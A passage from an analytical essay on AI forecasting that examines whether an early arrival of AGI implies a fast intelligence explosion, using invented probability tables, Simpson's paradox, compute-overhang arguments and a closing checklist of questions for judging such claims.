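But coding might be automated early because computers can test programs automatically, which makes coding unusually well suited to AI. In the AI Futures Model, going from automated coding to automating all research takes longer if AI has poor research taste when coding is automated. An early superhuman coder with poor taste could therefore lead to a slower takeoff than a late one with good taste.

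The result also depends on early arrival being a surprise. In December 2025, Lifland gave only a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before mid-2027. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project said in the title of its update that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027. In the earlier example, a forecaster who already thought there was an 80% chance that AGI was easy would raise the chance of a fast explosion only from 44% to 48% if AGI arrived by 2028. Some forecasters have already raised their estimates of AI's research taste because of recent progress. If they raised them again by as much when the coder arrived, they would count the same evidence twice.

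### Why a later AGI might take off more slowly

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. According to the note, the intelligence explosion in the 2027 world would likely be rapid and come largely from software. Progress after automation would probably be slower in the 2035 world and slower still in the 2045 world, where growth in chip production is more likely to be the main driver.

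One of Forethought's two reasons is that AI will probably automate the fast software loop before the two slower chip loops. But by 2045, AI might be able to automate all three, and automating the chip loops wouldn't slow the software loop. The later explosion would therefore be slower only if the software loop were weak. Reaching 2045 without an explosion is some evidence that it is weak, since a strong software loop might have started an explosion as soon as AI could do most of the research. So this argument also relies on a selection effect.

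The other reason is that if each improvement in AI is harder, slower or more expensive, both AGI and the progress after it will take longer. The strength of this reason depends on what makes the improvements hard to achieve. If they need a lot of thinking by a few talented people, AGI removes much of the difficulty by supplying millions of researchers. If they need large experiments, the difficulty remains, and a late AGI is a much better reason to expect a slow explosion.

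A slower explosion could still be very large. Kwa suspects, based on METR's simpler model, that existing trends in compute and automation would produce extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s, even if AI never fully automated coding or developed superhuman research taste.

### What would have made an early AGI possible

In Davidson's framework, AGI becomes possible when the effective compute of the largest training run reaches the training requirement. Fewer chips would be available in 2028 than in 2033, so AGI arriving in 2028 would imply either a lower training requirement or faster software progress than AGI arriving in 2033.

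By a rough calculation, an AGI in 2028 would suggest that the requirement was at least a few hundred times lower than Davidson's median of 10^36 operations. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which revised Davidson's model with data up to 2024, put the effective compute of leading systems at the end of that year at about 10^27 operations. The physical compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. At those rates, effective compute would reach about 3 × 10^31 by the end of 2028. If software improved tenfold a year instead, it would reach about 4 × 10^33, still about 250 times short of the median. To reach 10^36, software would have to improve about fortyfold every year.

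But faster growth in chips has also brought the forecasts forward. The update replaced Davidson's growth rates with the higher measured ones, which moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement to about 2 × 10^32 without changing the growth rates moved it to 2032, and making both changes moved it to late 2028.

In the original model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Davidson assumed that software would improve only about 1.3-fold a year, which leaves roughly 1.9-fold for physical compute. Both have grown more than twice as fast, so additional chips account for about as much of the unexpected growth as better algorithms do. An AGI in 2028 would have many more chips than Davidson expected for that date. To the extent that those extra chips explain its early arrival, the date is not evidence that AI could keep improving without more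 chips.

A year's difference in arrival also implies a smaller difference in difficulty once compute growth slows, which Lifland told AXRP he expects to happen in the 2030s. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, an AGI that is ten times as hard to train arrives about 11 months later. If effective compute triples each year, the delay is about 25 months. A very late AGI might therefore be only moderately harder to train than an early one.

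If AGI is easy to build, there could also be too few copies of it to speed up research much. Davidson calculates that by the time developers could train an AGI that needs 10^36 operations, they could run about 10 trillion copies. At the same ratio, they could run 100 million copies if training took 10^31 operations, and only 100,000 if it took 10^28. Davidson warns that below 10^28 there might not be enough AI researchers to accelerate progress significantly. By late 2026, growth in effective compute had probably ruled out a requirement that low, since leading systems would already have passed it.

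### Whether further improvements would be cheap

Even if an early AGI came from rapid progress in algorithms, the growth model supports expecting the next improvements to come easily only if software is improving faster than research input is growing. If software improves tenfold a year while research input triples, r is about 2.1, but if research input also grows tenfold, r is only 1. A company could therefore reach AGI early by expanding its research very quickly, even if algorithms were no easier to improve than expected.

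The opposite conclusion is that the developers of an early AGI would already have used up the easy ideas. Suppose its software is 100 times as efficient as people expected for that date. In the growth model, each further doubling of efficiency would then take about three times as much research as it would have at the expected level if β is 0.25, and ten times as much if β is 0.5.

The pace of progress just before AGI is a good test of this objection, because it already reflects any depletion of ideas up to that point. If software is still improving tenfold a year without a large increase in research effort, easy ideas have not run out, but if that pace takes much more effort than before, they are getting scarcer. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers have become ten times as productive while software progress has become two to three times as fast, which fits the second case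 better. But a shortage of compute for experiments would produce the same pattern, so her estimate doesn't show that ideas are running out.

It also matters whether progress came from many improvements or from one lucky discovery. Another discovery as important as the Transformer could bring AGI forward by years without making the next such discovery any more likely.

An early AGI might also have less room for improvement. Suppose it takes 10^28 physical operations to train, while an AGI five years later takes 10^30. Forethought estimates that a person learns with about 10^24 operations, so the early AGI could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and the later one a million times. Having less room for improvement would limit how far an explosion could go more than how quickly it started. A 10,000-fold gain is still more than 13 doublings, and Davidson and Houlden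 think AI could eventually become much more efficient than people.

Kokotajlo's view of current AI suggests that large improvements might still be possible after an early AGI. In the December 2025 update, he named two plausible weaknesses of today's methods: AI needs far more data than people do, and it doesn't keep learning from experience as they do. He thought that much larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all AI research without overcoming either weakness, and that breakthroughs on both would soon follow. An early AGI of this kind would still have two major improvements ahead of it, while a late one might have needed both just to become an AGI. People have worked on these problems for years, which suggests that the solutions may be hard to find. The amount of data an early AGI needed to learn a new skill would be better evidence of its room for improvement than the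 year it arrived.

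## When reasoning from an early date to a fast explosion is sound

An early AGI would have fewer chips than a late one, but it is also more likely to have been easy to build. Which of these matters more for the speed of the explosion depends on how much the arrival date reveals about difficulty.

### Combining the two effects

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is easy to build and a 70% chance that it is hard. The table gives the chance of a fast explosion in each case. All the numbers are invented.

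| | Early AGI | Late AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy | 50% | 70% |
| AGI is hard | 10% | 20% |

The late AGI has the higher chance in both rows because it has more compute.

Now suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving early if it is easy to build and a 10% chance if it is hard. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, AGI is easy in 300 and hard in 700, so it arrives early in 150 easy worlds and 70 hard ones. Of those 220 worlds, 75 + 7 = 82 (37%) have a fast explosion. AGI arrives late in the other 780 worlds, 150 easy and 630 hard, and 105 + 126 = 231 of them (30%) have a fast explosion. A fast explosion is therefore more likely after an early AGI, even though more compute raises the chance of one whether AGI is easy or hard.

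If the chance of early arrival is instead 30% in easy worlds and 20% in hard ones, the order reverses, and fast explosions are more common in late worlds than in early ones. The early worlds are 90 easy and 140 hard ones, and 45 + 14 = 59 of these 230 have fast explosions, or 26%. The late worlds are 210 easy and 560 hard ones, and 147 + 112 = 259 of these 770 have fast explosions, or 34%.

The two versions differ only in the link between date and difficulty. In the first, AGI was easy in 68% of early worlds and 19% of late ones. In the second, the figures are 39% and 27%, a difference too small to outweigh the late AGI's extra compute. If a hard AGI has a 10% chance of arriving early, the effects of difficulty and compute balance when an easy one has a 30% chance. So anyone who uses this table and claims that an early AGI implies a fast explosion is also claiming that an easy AGI is more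 than three times as likely as a hard one to arrive early.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid pandemic. A larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group a larger share died in China. Italy's overall share was higher because its patients were older. In the AGI example, difficulty plays the role that age plays here.

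If compute matters enough, the selection effect can't make an early AGI more likely than a late one to cause a fast explosion. For example, if even a hard AGI had a 55% chance of causing one when it came late, an early AGI would be less likely to do so, whatever the evidence about difficulty, because the early AGI's chance can't exceed 50%.

### Learning that AGI is early and making it early

The reversal also disappears if the date has nothing to do with difficulty. Suppose a government could set the date of AGI by decree. AGI would then be easy in 30% of early worlds and 30% of late ones, and the chances of a fast explosion would be

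early: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

late: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35%

In the first version of the example, someone who learns that AGI has arrived early should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a fast explosion from 31% to 37%, because the date tells them something about how hard AGI was to build. Someone who causes AGI to arrive early lowers the chance from 35% to 22%, because they change only how much compute AGI has.

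Confusing the two can lead to either of two mistakes. The fact that early AGIs tend to be explosive doesn't imply that delaying AGI would slow the explosion, since a delay doesn't make AGI harder to build. Altman's claim that short timelines bring a slower takeoff is about the effect of making AGI arrive early. Even if it is right, the news that AGI is coming sooner than expected might still be a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

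A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. That limits what a company could gain by hurrying, but the company could still have some influence. In the example, the government's choice of date changes the chance of a fast explosion by 13 percentage points while the technology stays the same.

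### Why gradual takeoffs bring AGI sooner

Cause and evidence also differ when one reasons from the speed of takeoff to the date. Learning that takeoff will be gradual can be evidence that AGI will arrive later, but a gradual takeoff causes it to arrive earlier. Suppose AGI needs ten years of research at the human pace. If takeoff is sudden, weaker AI systems contribute nothing and AGI arrives after ten years. If takeoff is gradual, AI might double the pace of research after four years. The remaining six years of work then take three, and AGI arrives after seven. Useful AI also attracts money and researchers, which would bring the date even closer unless companies already had as much of both as they could use.

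For a given difficulty, a more gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner, as it does in Davidson's model. But Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a gradual takeoff is also evidence for longer timelines. We can observe what AI can do today, though we don't know how hard AGI is. If takeoff will be gradual and AI can't yet do much valuable work, takeoff has barely begun and AGI must be some way off. If takeoff will be sudden, AI might look just as unimpressive a month before AGI.

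In the ten-year example, suppose an observer sees that AI isn't yet speeding up research. If takeoff is gradual, at least three years remain before AGI. If it is sudden, the observer could be at any point in the ten years, so there is a 30% chance that AGI is less than three years away. An AGI that arrived within three years would therefore prove that takeoff was sudden. Cotra makes a similar point in Planned Obsolescence, where she compares fast and slow takeoffs that both start from the automation of science in 2028. She adds that a slower takeoff would probably also start later.

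This argument was stronger when AI did little useful research. In the example, an observer who sees the pace of research double knows that takeoff is gradual and that AGI is at most three years away. By December 2026, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so AGI in 2028 would be much weaker evidence of a sudden takeoff than it would have seemed in 2020.

### Hastening AGI with more chips or better algorithms

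Any real policy that changes when AGI arrives also changes other things. For example, spending more on chips and doing more research on algorithms both make AGI arrive earlier, but they leave different amounts of room for improvement afterwards.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shows why. The model adds up three contributions to AI capability, each in orders of magnitude: spending, chip efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff starts when the total reaches 36. If developers get there by spending more, their software doesn't need to be as efficient, so more software improvements remain for the AI to find. A larger training run also needs a larger computer, which can run more AI researchers after training.

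In the model's main comparison, developers use up the room for higher spending three times as fast before takeoff. Peak progress during takeoff then rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the extra AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. These speeds are not believable as forecasts, and the model's description calls them illustrative, but the direction of the change makes sense. An AGI brought forward by spending could lead to a faster explosion than a later AGI that relied on better software.

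The effect disappears in the model if spending would have reached its limit before takeoff anyway. One reader objected that this limit isn't fixed, because the world's spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. A company that holds back today may leave even more room for a sudden increase later. So speeding up AGI by spending more could make the explosion faster or slower, depending on how much spending would have grown otherwise. More research on algorithms is more likely to slow the explosion, since it uses up improvements that AI would otherwise find during takeoff.

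### Pauses and compute overhang

A pause delays AGI without making it harder to build, so a delay caused by a pause isn't evidence that AGI was difficult. In the first version of the invented example, the chance of a fast explosion is 30% if AGI came late for ordinary reasons and 35% if it came late because of a pause.

The 35% figure is based on the assumption that chips accumulate during the pause. If the pause also stopped compute from growing, the late AGI would have only as much compute as an early one, and the chance would be 22%. So whether factories keep making chips can matter more than the pause.

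The length of the pause also matters. At the current growth rate, the world would have 98 times as much compute after a five-year pause, but only about 26% more after a three-month pause. With Davidson and Houlden's median λ, 26% more compute would make software progress about 15% faster.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire, including an overhang of compute or algorithms. People would also have had no chance to get used to weaker AI systems. In an extreme case, a pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

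But the size of the overhang depends on the kind of pause. If the leading company stops to take precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, so very little compute could accumulate in that time. A government moratorium or an international ban could last much longer. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when safety researchers have a real system to test. Such a short pause would limit how much compute accumulates, but because it would come late, any extra chips would be available to a very capable AI.

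The fear of a sudden catch-up has little historical support. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then jumped back to the old trend. He found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars began breaking the record in 1963. The record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend.

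Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its input, the input improves more slowly too.

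The last reason applies only partly to AI. A ban on all AI would ruin the market for AI chips, but a ban on training larger models would still let companies sell access to existing ones. Demand for AI output is already outgrowing supply, so factories might keep making chips at close to the old rate. Land speed records are a poor guide to how quickly developers would use those chips, because few people had money at stake in building faster cars.

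Even with the chips, developers might not catch up at once. They learn to do large training runs partly by doing slightly smaller ones, and a pause would interrupt that learning. But a limit on training compute could also push them to look for more efficient algorithms. Some of those might also work with more compute, which would make progress faster when the limit ended.

### Using the same milestones

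So far, "early" and "late" have referred to the same kind of AGI, but in debates, people with the shortest timelines tend to have a milder AGI in mind. Suppose mild AGI arrives in 2027, full AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. A forecaster who means mild AGI will say that AGI arrives in 2027 and takeoff lasts four years, while one who means full AGI will say that it arrives in 2030 and takeoff lasts one year. Both describe the same events, so the apparent link between early AGI and slow takeoff comes only from their different definitions.

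Definitions can also create a link in the other direction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff gradual if the world's output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy grows by about 3%. If output doubled within 2028, the takeoff would count as sudden even if AI had improved gradually inside the companies developing it. "If AGI comes by 2028, takeoff will be sudden" would then be almost true by definition, and would not be evidence about how AI research responds to more labour or compute.

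Measuring AI capability instead of output avoids this problem, but only if the measurement starts early enough. If AGI arrived tomorrow, it would be too late for a gradual takeoff to begin, but one might already have been under way for years.

### Assuming the same kind of AI

The selection effect depends on whatever made AGI easy or hard to reach also affecting the steps after it. It might not if a late AGI were a different kind of AI. The researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, thinks language models will never become AGI and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of algorithm that learns more like the human brain does.

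Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning system whose design is simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet people use it for everything from farming to rocket science. He therefore expects that there is a fairly simple algorithm with the same abilities. He guesses that it could learn to perform at human level on something like a single gaming chip, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022.

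He also expects superintelligence to follow soon after the first impressive results, and guesses that getting there would take at most two years and 30 person-years of research. Language models get many abilities quickly by imitating human text, but an AI that learns like a brain would have to work out nearly everything for itself. Once it could reach human level that way, it could keep improving. He compares it with AlphaZero, which taught itself board games from scratch and needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it.

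If Byrnes is right, a late AGI would have the faster explosion, and a compute shortage would do almost nothing to slow it. A late date would itself be a reason to expect a fast explosion, because it would suggest that language models had failed and Byrnes's kind of AI had replaced them. In another invented example, suppose an early AGI has a 30% chance of a fast explosion, while a late AGI has a 20% chance if it is a language model and an 80% chance if it is Byrnes's kind. A fast explosion is then more likely with the late AGI if the chance that it is Byrnes's kind is more than one in six.

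There are good reasons to doubt the details. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, storing them would take thousands of times the memory of a gaming chip. Several alternatives to the Transformer have matched it without clearly beating it, which may mean that better designs are scarce or that all these designs share the same weakness. Byrnes predicted that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines. METR found that AI has probably caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, which fits that prediction badly, although people still direct the work.

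Other prominent researchers share Byrnes's doubt about language models, but not the rest of his view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models won't be enough for human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the present as an "age of research again, just with big computers". A new kind of AI that could use those computers would start with far more compute than language models did.

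A new kind of AI could also come early. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as that within about five years.

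The article also argues that a new kind of AI might take over where language models stopped and continue at the same rate. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up to larger models, and they have now done that. If this is right, switching to a new kind of AI would make little difference to the date or the speed.

An early AGI based on language models might also discover Byrnes's algorithm. The early explosion would then start with a compute shortage that ended partway through.

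### Compute that responds to AGI

The invented tables hold the disadvantage of having few chips constant, but people would react to AGI by trying to get more. Suppose they reacted so strongly that, for a given difficulty, an early AGI had the same chance of a fast explosion as a late one, 70% if AGI was easy and 20% if it was hard. In the second version of the first example, where the date revealed little about difficulty, the chance of a fast explosion after an early AGI would rise from 26% to 40%, above the late AGI's 34%. Without the compute disadvantage, even weak evidence that AGI was easy is enough to make a fast explosion more likely after an early AGI than after a late one.

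New construction couldn't have that effect within a few months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Crusoe planned to finish a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, about two years after building began, and Meta's larger Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. Almost all the extra compute in a six-month explosion would therefore have to come from chips that other companies already use, or from orders placed before AGI arrived. New factories would also matter if the explosion lasted five years.

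A frightened government might instead take away some of a developer's chips or stop it from getting more. The early AGI's disadvantage would then be larger than its starting stock of chips suggests.

### Where the correlation comes from

The result of the first example depends on the gap between a 50% and a 10% chance of early arrival, but nobody can measure that gap, because no AGI has arrived yet. The simulation models can't supply it either, because part of the link they show between early arrival and a fast explosion comes from correlations that forecasters put in by hand.

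Past skills could provide some data. Researchers could list the tasks that AI mastered sooner than forecasters expected, and check whether AI went from average human performance to better than the best human unusually quickly on those tasks. The result would be better than a guess but not conclusive, since AI may master a task early only because a computer can check the answers.

A technology that was difficult to develop can still improve quickly afterwards. In one example Heninger found, the capacity of optical cables grew steadily over several generations, then stalled because the next generation needed three design changes at once. When engineers had all three, capacity grew so quickly that it returned to the old trend. AI Impacts doesn't count this as an overhang because the delay came from the technology itself. A late AGI could follow the same pattern if it had to wait for several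 discoveries that were useful only together.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice, as they might with AI's research taste. In the first version of the example, early arrival is five times as likely if AGI is easy. Suppose rapid progress in 2026 is three times as likely if AGI is easy, and a forecaster treats the two as independent evidence. The forecaster would then multiply the odds of an easy AGI by 15, raising its probability from 30% to 87% and the chance of a fast explosion to 45%. But if AGI couldn't have arrived early without rapid progress in 2026, the factor of five already includes that progress, and the correct figures are 68% for an easy AGI and 37% for a fast explosion.

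### A checklist

These questions help to judge a claim of the form "if AGI comes by year X, takeoff will be fast":

1. Which capability levels mark the start and end of takeoff, and would the claim use the same ones for a later AGI?
2. Is the claim about learning that AGI came early, or about making it come early? If someone is making it early, are they using more chips or better algorithms?
3. How much likelier is AGI by year X if it is easy than if it is hard? If forecasters expected it by then either way, the date reveals little.
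4. Would whatever made AGI easy also make the next improvements easy, and does any evidence support that besides a correlation the forecasters chose?
5. How much compute would the AGI have for each copy and each experiment, and how much more could its developer get before the explosion was over?
6. Would a later AGI be the same kind of AI?
7. Has the evidence that brought the date forward already raised the forecast of speed?
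8. Does "will be fast" mean more likely than not, or only likelier than after a late AGI? In the example where early arrival favoured a fast explosion, the chance was still only 37%.
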